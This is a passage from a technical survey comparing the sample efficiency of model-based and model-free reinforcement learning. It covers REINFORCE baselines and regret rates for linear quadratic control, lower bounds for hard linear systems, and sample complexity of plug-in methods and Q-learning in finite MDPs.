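∇E[C(τ)] = E[C(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The density p(τ) is a product with two factors for each step: the density of the input given the state, and the density of the next state given the state and input. The second factor is the unknown dynamics, but it does not contain K, so it disappears when we differentiate the logarithm. The first factor is Gaussian with mean Kxₜ and variance σ_u², the variance of the added noise. The gradient of its logarithm is ηₜxₜᵀ/σ_u², so

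∇E[C(τ)] = (1/σ_u²) E[Σ ηₜxₜᵀ C(τ)]

The learner chose ηₜ and observed xₜ and the costs, so it can compute the expression inside the expectation from a single trajectory. If costs were high after it added ηₜ in state xₜ, the step changes K to shift the input in similar states away from the direction of ηₜ. Over many trajectories, chance variation in the costs averages out, leaving the effect of the inputs.

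After trajectory i, the algorithm takes the step

K ← Proj(K − αᵢgᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient estimate and αᵢ is a step size that shrinks as 1/i. The projection Proj replaces any K whose norm exceeds a fixed limit with the nearest matrix within the limit. Strictly, gᵢ estimates the gradient of the cost with the added noise included, but in these systems that cost has the same minimum, K*.

### What a baseline does

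The estimator above is correct on average but very noisy. Two changes reduce the noise without affecting the average. An input cannot influence costs that came before it, so the algorithm can leave those out. It can also subtract from the remaining costs any function of the current state, known as a *baseline*. Given xₜ, the noise ηₜ has mean zero, so ηₜ times a function of xₜ has mean zero too. The estimator becomes

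g = (1/σ_u²) Σ ηₜxₜᵀΨₜ

where Ψₜ is the remaining cost minus the baseline. Tu and Recht analyse three versions:

- The *simple* baseline subtracts only the current cost |xₜ|². Tu and Recht describe it as effectively no baseline.
- The *value-function* baseline subtracts the expected cost from xₜ onward under the current K.
- The *advantage* version also replaces the actual later costs with their expected value given xₜ and uₜ. Ψₜ is then the Q-function minus the value function, which measures how much worse this input is than the policy's average input.

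Suppose n = 10, d = 5, T = 50 and ρ = 0.5, both noise variances are 1, and K is already optimal. When 49 costs remain, their sum averages about 551, so the simple baseline multiplies ηₜ by roughly 551 whether the perturbation helped or hurt. The value function removes this average and leaves a random remainder with a standard deviation of about 35, mostly due to noise at other steps. With the advantage, Ψₜ has a standard deviation of 0.8, all of it due to ηₜ.

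These factors are squared in the variance. With the simple baseline, the gradient estimate from one trajectory has a typical size of about 17,000 even at the optimum, where the true gradient is zero. Under Tu and Recht's step-size rule, an estimate of that size on the first trajectory would move K by about 700, although K* is only 2.2 away from K = 0. The projection keeps K bounded, and the shrinking steps eventually average out the noise.

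### The gap

Theorem 2.5 gives a lower bound on the limit of N × excess cost for each version of REINFORCE. Tu and Recht work out these bounds for the family A = ρUUᵀ, B = ρU. The table compares the results with the order from Theorem 2.4. The third column evaluates the orders at n = 10, d = 5 and T = 50, ignoring constants. The last column gives the actual limits for ρ = 0.5 and unit noise variances, calculated from the formulas in the proofs.

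| Algorithm | Order of N × excess cost | Order for the example | Actual limit at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd | 50 | 65 |
| REINFORCE, simple baseline | T²dn³ | 12.5 million | 4.8 million |
| REINFORCE, value function | Tdn² | 25,000 | 29,000 |
| REINFORCE, advantage | d²n | 250 | 52 |

The lowest possible cost in this example is 500, because unit noise in each of ten coordinates adds to the cost for 50 steps. With no control, the cost is about 581. The limits in the last column imply that the fitted model needs about 13 trajectories to get within 1 per cent of the optimum. REINFORCE needs about 5,900 with the value-function baseline and nearly a million with the simple one.

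Dividing each order by T gives the excess cost per step, which depends on trajectory length differently for each algorithm. For the fitted model it is nd/(NT), so doubling the trajectory length halves it. With the value-function baseline it is dn²/N, so longer trajectories do not reduce it. With the simple baseline it is Tdn³/N, so longer trajectories increase it, because every extra step adds irrelevant cost to the factor that multiplies ηₜ.

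Matni and colleagues found the same ranking when they simulated a system that does not meet the theorems' conditions. It had three state variables and two inputs, so the input could not fully cancel the state, and control effort was penalised. Over 100 trials, the fitted model did substantially better than REINFORCE with two baselines. It also beat derivative-free search, which perturbs K itself, and *policy iteration*, which repeatedly estimates the Q-function and switches to the controller that minimises it. This is some evidence that the gap is not caused by the theorems' restrictions, though it comes from only one small system.

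### What the exact advantage reveals

In the last column of the table, REINFORCE with the advantage does slightly better than the fitted model, which reverses the order in the third column. The lower bound in Theorem 2.5 contains a factor ρ² that the order d²n leaves out. The actual limits are

fitted model: d[n + d(1−ρ²)/(1+ρ²)]

advantage: ½d(d+4)ρ² [n − dρ²/(1+2ρ²)]

where the first formula omits a small correction for finite T. When n is much larger than d, the ratio of the second to the first is about (d+4)ρ²/2. It does grow in proportion to d, as Tu and Recht report, but it can start well below 1. For n = 10 and d = 5, the limits for the fitted model and the advantage version are about 52 and 154 at ρ = 0.9, but 74 and 2 at ρ = 0.1.

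Tu and Recht assume that the algorithm knows the exact value function and advantage for every K it tries, so this is not evidence that policy gradient is efficient when ρ is small. In practice, the algorithm would have to estimate both, because computing them requires A and B. They acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic but argue that it can only help policy gradient, which makes the comparison with the value-function baseline more convincing, since the fitted model still performs better.

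The exact advantage, however, gives away the answer. Suppose that the learner uses K = 0. At the last step where it chooses an input, the advantage is

2uᵀBᵀAx + uᵀBᵀBu − σ_u² Tr(BᵀB)

This expression contains none of the system's noise. It is linear in the entries of BᵀA and BᵀB, and K* is −(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀA. For n = 10 and d = 5 there are 65 distinct entries, so 65 trajectories with one exact advantage value each would determine K* without error. REINFORCE does not use the values this way, but they still carry information about the dynamics that no learner could get from the trajectories alone.

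Tu and Recht write in the abstract of the published version that the gap persists with baselines commonly used in practice. Their Theorem 2.5 supports this for the value-function baseline. For the advantage, it shows only that an idealised algorithm does worse than the model-based method once d is large enough for the given ρ. Practitioners use estimated advantages, and the theorem does not account for the difficulty of estimating them.

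### The lower bound for all methods

Theorem 2.6 is a minimax lower bound for the same family. It covers every algorithm that uses inputs of the form Kx + η, with K of norm at most 1, even if the algorithm adapts K after each trajectory. If d is at most n/2 and d(n−d) exceeds a fixed constant, every such algorithm has excess cost at least of order d(n−d)/N on some system with ρ below 1/4. Since n−d is at least n/2, this bound is of order nd/N, which the fitted model achieves, so no such algorithm can improve on the fitted model's worst-case dependence on n and d.

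The proof relies on systems in which the input has very little effect. The problem is hardest when ρ² is of order (n−d)/(TN), so with n = 10, d = 5, T = 50 and N = 1,000, ρ is only about 0.01. The data then contain too little information about U for any method to find the right controller. The wrong controller adds little loss per step, but the total over a whole trajectory is still of order nd/N.

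Theorems 2.4 and 2.6 don't quite match, because Theorem 2.4 fixes a system and lets N grow, while the worst system in Theorem 2.6 changes with N. Together they show that nd is the right order, but not that the fitted model achieves it uniformly over the family at any given N.

This bound covers only methods that learn from the trajectories alone. Like other minimax bounds, it does not separate model-based from model-free methods, so it leaves open whether a model-free method can also achieve nd/N.

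### Finite data and step sizes

The upper and lower bounds for both algorithms are all limits as N grows. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) explains that such limits give the sharpest description of an algorithm when data are plentiful, but with finite data they are only heuristics and can mislead when the dimension is comparable to the number of samples. Finite-sample bounds hold once there is a stated minimum amount of data, called the *burn-in* period, but their constants are usually much larger.

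The example shows how long a burn-in can last. Using no control has an excess cost of 81. For REINFORCE with the simple baseline, the limiting formula gives an excess cost of 4.8 million/N, which stays above 81 until N reaches about 60,000. For smaller N, the algorithm would do worse than its starting point under the formula, but the formula leaves out the projection, which strongly affects the actual result. The ratio of 75,000 between the limits for the simple baseline and the fitted model therefore does not apply to experiments with a few thousand trajectories.

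Fitted models can also fail with limited data. Matni and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable system with three state variables and controlled it with the plug-in method. Even after 100 trajectories of six steps, about 10 per cent of the resulting controllers left the system unstable. Such a controller has infinite expected cost over an infinite horizon. Theorem 2.4 excludes this problem because Tu and Recht assume a stable A and a fixed horizon. Tsiamis and colleagues point out that finding how many samples the plug-in method needs to stabilise an unknown system requires a finite-sample analysis.

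Theorem 2.5 also covers only one rule for the step size, αᵢ = 1/(mi) with m = 2(T−1)σ_w²σ_d², where σ_d is the smallest singular value of B. A learner that does not know B could not compute this step size. Tu and Recht left to future work an extension to *Polyak–Ruppert averaging*, which returns the average of all the algorithm's controllers instead of the last one. Averaging makes the limit less sensitive to the step size, but it would hardly change the result for the family in the table, because all the singular values of B equal ρ and the rule is already close to ideal. By the standard formula for averaged gradient descent, it would lower REINFORCE's limits at ρ = 0.5 by less than 2 per cent. The gap comes from the variance of the gradient estimates, which averaging the controllers does not change.

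### A gap between two algorithms

REINFORCE uses each trajectory for a single gradient step and then discards it, while the model-based method fits its model to all N trajectories in one regression. Other model-free methods can reuse data. Policy iteration, for example, can evaluate each new controller with transitions gathered under earlier ones. Theorem 2.5 does not cover such methods, and its proof depends on the variance of one particular gradient estimator.

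Sun and colleagues write that Tu and Recht's gap is between model-based methods and "a particular model-free algorithm", and is not a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. Their own 2^H lower bound, for a different class of problems, covers a family of algorithms, including policy gradient methods. Tu and Recht left a bound of that kind for LQR to future work.

Proving that model-free methods as a family do worse than model-based ones on this control problem would require a definition of "model-free" and a proof that every method satisfying it has an excess cost above order nd/N. Tu and Recht's theorems provide neither. Model-free methods with better rates than REINFORCE have since appeared, so the factors of n and T in the table don't measure the excess cost that every model-free method must incur.

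## Later results for linear systems

The error bounds known in 2019 for model-free learning on LQR fell more slowly with more data than those for the plug-in method, and grew faster with the dimension of the system. Later algorithms have closed the gap in how error falls with data. A policy gradient method now matches the plug-in method's regret as a function of time, and several model-free methods match its dependence on the target error ε. The gap in dimension dependence is still unsettled, because the newer bounds either depend more heavily on dimension or do not show the dependence.

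### Why small model errors cost little

The plug-in method treats a fitted model as exact, even though small errors can build up over a long run. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that once the model is accurate enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times the square of the model error.

The extra cost grows roughly with the square of the model error, for two reasons. The solution of the Riccati equation changes smoothly with A and B, so a small model error produces an error of about the same order in K. The cost also has zero slope at the best K, so a small error in K raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error.

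For the system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with cost x² + u², a model ten times as accurate gives a controller whose excess cost is about a hundred times smaller. The best controller is uₜ = Kxₜ with K = −0.618, and its average cost is 1.618 when the noise has unit variance. A learner that overestimates A, the coefficient of xₜ, by 0.1 computes K = −0.703, which raises the average cost by 0.021. Overestimating A by 0.01 raises the cost by only 0.00021.

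With N samples, the model error shrinks as 1/√N, so the excess cost shrinks as 1/N. An earlier robust method by Dean and colleagues designs a controller that tolerates any model error up to a stated size. Its bound on the excess cost is proportional to the error itself, so the bound shrinks only as 1/√N. But the robust method has an advantage when data are scarce. Mania and colleagues point out that the plug-in controller needs a much more accurate model before it is guaranteed to stabilise the system.

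### The best possible regret

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that any learner that has to control the system while learning about it has regret at least of order d√(nT) after T steps, ignoring logarithms and quantities specific to the system. They also showed that a version of the plug-in method achieves this rate. It starts from a controller that stabilises the system, re-estimates A and B at intervals that double in length, and adds random noise to the inputs from the latest plug-in controller.

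The learner needs this noise because, as in policy evaluation, data gathered under a fixed K determine only A + BK. Under u = −0.618x, the system above, where A = B = 1, produces the same data as one with A = 1.062 and B = 1.1. A learner that always plays −0.618x therefore can't tell the two systems apart, even though the best controller for the second is K = −0.639.

A rough calculation shows where d√(nT) comes from. Adding noise of variance σ_u² to each of d inputs raises the total cost by about dσ_u²T. The noise makes it possible to estimate the nd combinations of parameters that cannot be identified under good control, with a total squared error of about nd/(σ_u²T). The excess cost per step is proportional to the squared model error, so over T steps it adds about nd/σ_u². The two costs are equal when σ_u² = √(n/T), and each is then d√(nT). If the excess cost were proportional to the model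 error instead of its square, the same trade-off would give regret of order T^(2/3), the rate that Dean and colleagues had proved for their robust method.

Simchowitz and Foster also improved the dependence on dimension. The earlier bound by Mania and colleagues was of order √((n+d)³T), which is about 12 times larger than the new bound when n = 100 and d = 10.

The lower bound applies to every algorithm, whether or not it fits a model, so regret that grows as d√(nT) became a clear target for model-free methods.

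### Policy iteration

In the first serious attempt, *Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Krauth, Tu and Recht (2019) analysed a version of policy iteration that estimates the Q-function by LSTD-Q in each round. They proved that about (n+d)³/h² transitions per round are enough to bring K within h of the best controller, and that the number of rounds grows only as log(1/h).

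Here h is an error in K, so the 1/h² rate is not directly comparable with rates for the cost. An error of h in K raises the cost by order h², times a factor of at most d because h measures the error only in the worst direction. Policy iteration therefore already had a 1/ε rate in excess cost in 2019, up to logarithmic factors.

Its dependence on dimension looks worse. Least squares estimates n(n+d) parameters, so the quadratic rule suggests that the plug-in method needs on the order of n(n+d)/ε samples. For n = 100 and d = 10, n(n+d) is 11,000, while (n+d)³ is about 1.3 million. These upper bounds cannot prove a gap, but Krauth and colleagues note that, by Tu and Recht's asymptotic results, the cubic dependence is sharp for the LSTD-Q step.

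Policy iteration also had worse regret, T^(2/3), because it learns less than a model fit does from small exploration noise. A model fit regresses the next state on the input, and the squared error of its estimates falls as 1/(σ_u²T). The Q-function is quadratic, so LSTD-Q has to use products of two inputs as features. The variance of these products is proportional to σ_u⁴, so the squared error falls only as 1/(σ_u⁴T). When σ_u = 0.1, the first rate has a factor of 100 and the second a factor of 10,000. Over T steps, estimation error adds regret of order 1/σ_u⁴ and the exploration noise adds order σ_u²T. Choosing σ_u to balance the two gives T^(2/3).

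This rate was still slightly better than that of an earlier model-free algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Krauth and colleagues left open whether any model-free method could achieve a √T rate.

### Policy gradient at the optimal rate

Cassel and Koren (2021) answered this question in *Online Policy Gradient for Model Free Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators* with a method that uses the states only to compute the inputs. The method adds a random matrix of size r to the current K, runs the perturbed controller until the system settles, and records the cost of the last step. It estimates the gradient by averaging these costs, each multiplied by its perturbation. It then takes a gradient step and repeats the process with a larger number of smaller perturbations.

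Larger perturbations add cost but make the gradient estimate less noisy. Over m perturbed runs, the squared error of the estimate is about 1/(r²m), and the excess cost of the resulting controller is of the same order, which adds up to about 1/r² over the next m runs. Cassel and Koren proved that the cost of exploring is proportional to r²m, including the cost of letting the system settle after each switch. Setting r² = 1/√m makes both parts √m, which leads to regret of order √T. If the cost of exploring were proportional to rm, the regret would again be of order T^(2/3).

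The T^(2/3) rate was therefore a property of particular algorithms and proofs. Cassel and Koren say their result closes the theoretical gap between model-based and model-free methods, which is right for the dependence on T. They acknowledge that their bounds have gaps in dimension dependence similar to those Tu and Recht found, and suggest that a more refined analysis might reduce them.

### From a high power of 1/ε to 1/ε

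A parallel line of work studies methods that learn a controller before using it, and measures how many interactions they need to reach an excess cost of ε. Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that policy gradient finds the best controller for LQR with a number of interactions polynomial in 1/ε. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, list the later rates for gradient methods as 1/ε⁵, 1/ε², 1/ε^(3/2) and finally 1/ε. Ignoring constants, these are 10 billion, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 interactions at ε = 0.01.

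Some of the faster rates depended on *two-point* gradient estimates, which run two slightly different controllers from the same starting state and compare their costs, so that the effect of the starting state largely cancels. In practice the starting state is often random and can't be repeated. Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability*, avoided both this requirement and the usual need for a stabilising controller to start from. Their method learns the controllers for a finite horizon, starting with the last step and working backwards. Over a finite horizon every cost is finite, even if a controller is unstable. Their rate is about 1/h², where h is again an error in K, which corresponds to about 1/ε in excess cost.

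Li and Xie reach about 1/ε with a nearly constant number of interactions per gradient step. The main difficulty is that a single bad step can make the controller unstable, which makes the cost infinite and the gradient undefined. They prove that if the steps are small enough, the controller stays stable throughout with high probability. They also argue that model-free methods have a practical advantage, because a model-based learner has to collect a good deal of data before it can improve its controller, while their method improves the controller steadily from the start.

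Neither of these papers includes noise in the transitions. Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression*, obtained 1/ε with Gaussian noise, using a single data set for all gradient steps.

### What the bounds have in common

The table compares these results. Rates in T are for regret, ε is excess cost, and h is error in K.

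| Result | Noise | Cost | How the method improves K | Rate | Dimension in the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and Foster | Gaussian | average | fitted model, no gradient | √T | d√n |
| Krauth and colleagues | Gaussian | average | estimated Q-function, no gradient | 1/h²; T^(2/3) | (n+d)³ for 1/h² |
| Cassel and Koren | bounded | average | gradient from one perturbed controller at a time | √T | d·n^1.5, plus hidden factors |
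| Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues | only in the starting state | total | gradient from one cost at a time | 1/h² | not shown |
| Song and colleagues | Gaussian | average | gradient from estimated matrices | 1/ε | not shown |
| Li and Xie | only in the starting state | total | noisy gradient from a few interactions | 1/ε | not shown |

Mania and colleagues' 1/N rate for the plug-in method is equivalent to 1/ε, so the rates in ε and T agree. But they do not all describe the same problem. Averaging out noise at every step is harder than dealing with randomness only in the starting state.

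The last column is much less settled. The explicit factor in Cassel and Koren's bound, d·n^1.5, is n times the optimal d√n. But the bound also contains κ³⁶, where κ depends on the dimension. Its square is at least four times the starting controller's average cost, divided by lower limits on the noise variance and the cost weights. With noise in all n coordinates, that cost grows at least in proportion to n, so κ² is at least 4n and κ³⁶ is at least (4n)¹⁸. The bound on the size of the noise and the time the system needs to settle also grow with n. With all these factors, the full bound grows at least as fast as d·n²¹.

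This means we cannot determine from the bound whether model-free learning adds a factor of n or no extra factor, but this limitation should not be read as a prediction of the algorithm's behaviour. Simchowitz and Foster were more careful here, because the other quantities in their bounds are matrix norms that do not necessarily grow with n.

Tu and Recht's question about dimension is still open. The results since then are upper bounds for other algorithms, and an algorithm whose upper bound contains a large power of n could still do as well as the plug-in method.

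### Estimating matrices without estimating a model

Whether the method of Song and colleagues counts as model-free depends on the definition. The gradient of the cost depends on A and B only through a few products. For a given controller with cost matrix P, the method estimates P, BᵀPB and BᵀPA, which are enough to compute an improved K. It uses the same set of recorded transitions for every controller, solving a new regression each time.

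A least-squares fit of A and B could use the same records. The method also requires the noise covariance, and it draws the starting state of each transition at random, which in practice requires a simulator or a way to reset the system. These features make it look somewhat like a model-based method. Song and colleagues still call it model-free, but they treat it as a third category, separate from identifying the whole system and from estimating gradients from costs alone.

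The method is model-free under the informal definition used for linear systems, because it never estimates the dynamics. BᵀPB and BᵀPA are parts of the Q-function, which does not determine the dynamics. For example, the systems xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ and xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ − uₜ have the same Q-function for every controller, because the cost of a state does not depend on its sign. A learner that has the exact Q-function can control either system, but it cannot predict the sign of the next state.

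The statistical difficulty of LSTD also remains when data are reused. Noise in the next state's features would again bias ordinary least squares, and Song and colleagues correct this bias with their own estimation procedure. Each transition still supplies one equation, and there are (n+d)(n+d+1)/2 unknowns.

Some authors avoid the argument by using different terms. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data*, Song and Iannelli (2025) call a method *indirect* if it uses the data to estimate a model and *direct* if it computes a policy from the data without estimating one. These terms describe the computation and do not specify how much information about the dynamics the learner keeps.

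### Learning without noise

If the transitions contain no noise, each one gives n exact equations, and n+d transitions from linearly independent pairs of state and input determine A and B completely. With n = 10 and d = 5, that is 15 transitions. The Riccati equation then gives the best controller to any accuracy, so the number of transitions does not depend on ε. Li and Xie mention this themselves.

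Their guarantee for policy gradient in the same noise-free setting is an upper bound of order 1/ε on the number of interactions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 interactions for ε = 0.01 and a million for ε = 0.000001. The plug-in method would need 15 in both cases. The upper bound doesn't prove that policy gradient needs so many interactions, but the guarantee is very far from the best possible.

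Not all model-free methods have this problem. Without noise, the Bellman equation for the Q-function is also exact, and each transition gives one equation for the entries of the Q-function's matrix. With n = 10 and d = 5, the matrix has 120 distinct entries, so 120 suitable transitions determine it. LSTD-Q can reuse these transitions for every later controller, so policy iteration started from a stabilising controller can reach any accuracy with more computation but no more data.

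Policy gradient therefore differs from both other methods in its dependence on ε. The remaining gap between the plug-in method and policy iteration is a factor of 120/15 = 8, or (n+d+1)/2 in general. This is the same kind of gap as in policy evaluation, and it also applies only to this way of learning the Q-function.

### Simulations

Krauth and colleagues compared the methods offline on a system the same size as the one Matni and colleagues simulated. The plug-in method again needed the least data. After a million time steps, derivative-free search did best among the model-free methods, and policy iteration did nearly as well.

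Krauth and colleagues' online test used a slightly unstable system with three state variables and three inputs, in which an uncontrolled deviation can double in about 29 steps. Over 100 trials, the plug-in method had much lower regret than either policy iteration or the algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. These two performed similarly, with the latter slightly ahead. Krauth and colleagues note that this agrees with that group's own experiments. The comparison predates the √T policy gradient method, so it does not cover the newer algorithms.

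Song and Iannelli tested how noisy gradients affect policy gradient on a model of a Boeing 747 with five state variables and four inputs. They added random errors to the exact gradient and ran each setting 100 times. With an error variance of 1 and a step size of 0.0005, the method converged to a suboptimal controller. With a variance of 5, it diverged. Reducing the step size to 0.0002 restored convergence, but again to a suboptimal controller. The plug-in method has no step size to tune, a practical advantage that rates in ε do not reflect.

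### Systems that are hard for every learner

Most of the guarantees so far contain a factor that depends on the system, and most assume that the learner starts with a stabilising controller. For some systems, the factor is very large and finding a stabilising controller is the main difficulty.

In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) give an example with two state variables. At each step, the first keeps its value and adds α times the second, and the input sets the second. The learner can stop the first variable from drifting only by pushing it through the second, which requires knowing the sign of α. If α is 0.01 and the noise and the input both have variance 1, the learner needs about 20,000 steps before its estimate of α is two standard errors from zero. If α is 0.001, it needs about 2 million.

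A chain of such links can make the required data grow exponentially with the chain's length. Suppose the input drives one end of a chain, each variable passes half its value to the next, and noise disturbs only the far end. After ten links, an input of size 1 moves the far end by about 0.001, and the learner has to detect this movement against noise of size 1. Each extra link halves the signal and quadruples the required data, so ten links multiply the required data by about a million. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, used weakly coupled chains to prove that every method of identifying the system can need exponentially many samples, unless the energy of the inputs grows exponentially instead.

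A learner does not always have to identify a system to control it, so this did not show that control is hard. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that, for some classes of systems, every learner needs a number of samples exponential in n to find a stabilising controller. For others, the regret of every learner grows as √T multiplied by a factor exponential in n. They also proved that, for systems kept a fixed distance from being uncontrollable, the difficulty is at most exponential in the *controllability index*, the number of steps the inputs need to reach every state variable. This index is 1 if the inputs act on every variable directly, and n for a chain of n variables with a single input at one end. A system with many variables can therefore be easy to learn if this index is small.

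#### When identification is easy but control is not

The stabilisation result relies on noise that does not reach every variable. Noise in all of them would keep the whole chain moving and make the couplings easier to estimate. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that even then the number of samples needed to stabilise a system can grow exponentially with its dimension.

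In their construction, the first variable grows by a factor of r > 1 at each step on its own, and the input reaches it only through a chain of couplings of size v. The chain weakens the input so much that a stabilising controller has to respond to the first variable with very large inputs. If the input also has a tiny direct effect m on the first variable, these large inputs can amplify that effect enough to destabilise the system. Zeng and colleagues proved that no single controller stabilises both the system with m = 0 and the one with m = 2(2v/(r−1))ⁿ. The learner therefore has to tell the two systems apart, although they differ by an exponentially small amount.

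For r = 3 and v = 0.25, with noise and inputs of variance 1, their theorem implies that a 95 per cent chance of success on both systems takes at least about 0.95 × 16ⁿ steps. That is about a million steps for n = 5 and a trillion for n = 10.

They also tested the plug-in method on such systems, with r = 3.2 and v between 1.01 and 1.09. The only unknown was the direct effect of the input, a single number that is easy to estimate by least squares. Even so, the number of steps needed for 90 per cent of 200 runs to produce a stabilising controller grew exponentially with n.

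#### Noisy gradients

In *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?*, Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) asked how accurately anyone can estimate the gradient of the cost from data. They considered a stable chain in which each variable passes twice its value to the next. A disturbance of size 1 at the start of the chain grows to 2, then 4, then 8 as it travels. The input enters one link behind the disturbance, so it cannot catch up. A second input has no effect on the chain, but the learner cannot rule out a small effect, which the chain would amplify.

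They proved that with N trajectories of T steps and average input energy β, any gradient estimate near the optimum has an error of at least order 4ⁿ/√(βNT). Keeping the error below a fixed level therefore takes 16 times as much data for each additional state variable. With unit noise, however, the system's lowest achievable cost also grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ, so the theorem does not show that the error grows relative to the cost, which is often the comparison that matters in practice.

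The bound covers every way of estimating the gradient from the data, including fitting a model and computing the gradient from it. In simulations of a one-variable system, Ziemann and colleagues tested a least-squares model and a gradient estimate from perturbed controllers. The errors of both became very large as the input's effect approached zero.

#### Why these exponentials do not separate the families

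Like other minimax bounds, these apply to both model-based and model-free methods. Each proof uses two systems that produce nearly identical data but need different controllers or have different gradients, so any learner, including one that fits a model, will do badly on at least one of them.

One family could still need more samples than the other on these systems, since a lower bound of 16ⁿ for all methods allows one method to need 16ⁿ samples and another 100ⁿ. Proving such a gap would require showing that a model-based method succeeds with too little data for any model-free method to succeed.

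## Finite problems with a simulator

Theorists understand finite MDPs much better than linear systems. They know the minimum number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors, and when the required accuracy is high, at least one model-based method and one model-free method achieve it.

The sharpest results assume a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Kearns and Singh introduced this setting in 1999. Chen and colleagues explain that it separates learning from exploration, the problem of reaching the relevant states. The theorems usually assume that the learner knows the rewards and that they lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). The learner must estimate the correct value of every state to within ε, or find a policy whose value is within ε of optimal from any starting state.

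### Two ways to use the samples

The plug-in method draws N next states for every pair of state and action, fills a table with the observed frequencies and computes the best policy for this fitted table. *Value iteration* can compute this policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to the whole table of Q-values, which takes computing time but no further data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) notes that each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.99 the error halves about every 69 rounds.

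With a simulator, Q-learning can update every Q-value in each round, using one new next state s′ for every pair:

Q(s,a) ← (1−η) Q(s,a) + η [r(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The expression in square brackets is the *target* and η is the step size. After the update, Q-learning discards the samples.

A fitted table of observed transitions only can be much smaller than a full model of S²A numbers, since each sample adds at most one entry. When data are scarce, an algorithm that stores such a table might therefore count as model-free under a definition based on memory. Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring a model-free algorithm to use little memory however many samples it collects.

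### The best possible sample size

For the fitted table, Chen and colleagues give a total sample size of order

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

ignoring logarithms. They also prove a minimax lower bound of the same order, which applies both to finding a good policy and to estimating the Q-function.

A small example shows where the third power of 1/(1−γ) comes from. A machine earns 1 a day until it breaks down, and nothing after that. If it survives each day with probability p, its value is 1/(1−γp). Chen and colleagues set p = (4γ−1)/(3γ) in their proof. For γ = 0.99, the machine has about a 1 in 297 chance of breaking down each day, and its value is 75.

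To estimate this value to within 1, a learner has to know the daily breakdown probability to within about 5 per cent. That takes some 350 observed breakdowns, or about 104,000 samples. At γ = 0.999, with p adjusted to match, it takes about 1,000 times as many. The squared sensitivity of the value to p grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, but breakdowns also become rarer, which reduces the variance of the estimate of p by a factor of 1−γ. (The variance cancelled one of four powers in the same way for a linear system near instability.)

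The full lower bound uses many copies of this machine, each with several actions. In one version of the problem, one action in one state gives a slightly better chance of survival than the others. The learner has to test every state-action pair to find it, which is why the bound includes the factor SA.

### Why the whole table need not be accurate

The transition table has S²A entries, but the required number of samples grows only as SA, so the fitted table can give accurate values even when most of its entries are wrong.

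Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with probability 0.001, and half of these states have value 10 and the other half 0. After 100 samples, at least 900 of the estimated probabilities are zero. The absolute errors in the table's row for this action add up to at least 1.8, out of a possible 2. But planning uses this row only to calculate the average value of the next state. The true average is 5, and the estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.5. With a million states, the row would be even less accurate, but the standard error would still be 0.5.

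The exact formula for policy evaluation contains the same average. If P is the true transition matrix under the policy, P̂ the estimate and V the true value function, then the error in the estimated value function is

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V

The errors in P̂ enter only through the product (P̂ − P)V, which has one entry per state. The inverse matrix then adds up these entries along the future path, with discounting.

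A crude bound on this sum gives a fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Values range up to 1/(1−γ), so each average could have a standard error of order 1/((1−γ)√N), and about 1/(1−γ) such errors accumulate. However, the value of the next state cannot have a high variance at every step. Chen and colleagues show that the discounted sum of these variances along a path is at most of order 1/(1−γ)², which the crude bound allows for a single step. This reduces the fourth power to the third.

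Finding a policy is harder to analyse than evaluating one, because the learner chooses the policy using the same samples that contain the errors. An early proof by Azar and colleagues (2013) handled this by requiring at least S²A/(1−γ)² samples in total. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, that is 100 billion samples, ten times the optimal order at ε = 1.

Later proofs remove this requirement by changing one state of the fitted model at a time. In the changed model, the state leads only back to itself and gives a constant reward. With the right constant, every state keeps its value from the original fitted model. The samples drawn at the changed state then affect these values only through this single constant. A proof that covers a fine grid of possible constants therefore covers every case, but adds a logarithmic factor to the bound. With this technique, Chen and colleagues obtain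 the optimal order for every meaningful accuracy, however coarse.

### The extra factor in Q-learning

The sample complexity of Q-learning depends strongly on the step size. A natural choice is η = 1/t in round t, which makes each Q-value the plain average of all its targets so far. This slows learning because the average still includes early targets, which Q-learning computed from poor Q-values. Even in a noiseless state that gives a reward of 1 forever, Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and a starting value of zero would need about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds to halve the initial error.

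With better step sizes, such as 1/(1+(1−γ)t), the best upper bounds on the number of samples had a fifth power of 1/(1−γ). The true power had to be at least three, because of the minimax bound. Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, put it at four or more for ordinary Q-learning, but Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, point out that this rested on numerical experiments. They then proved that Q-learning needs at most on the order of

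SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples, again ignoring logarithms, and that the fourth power is unavoidable.

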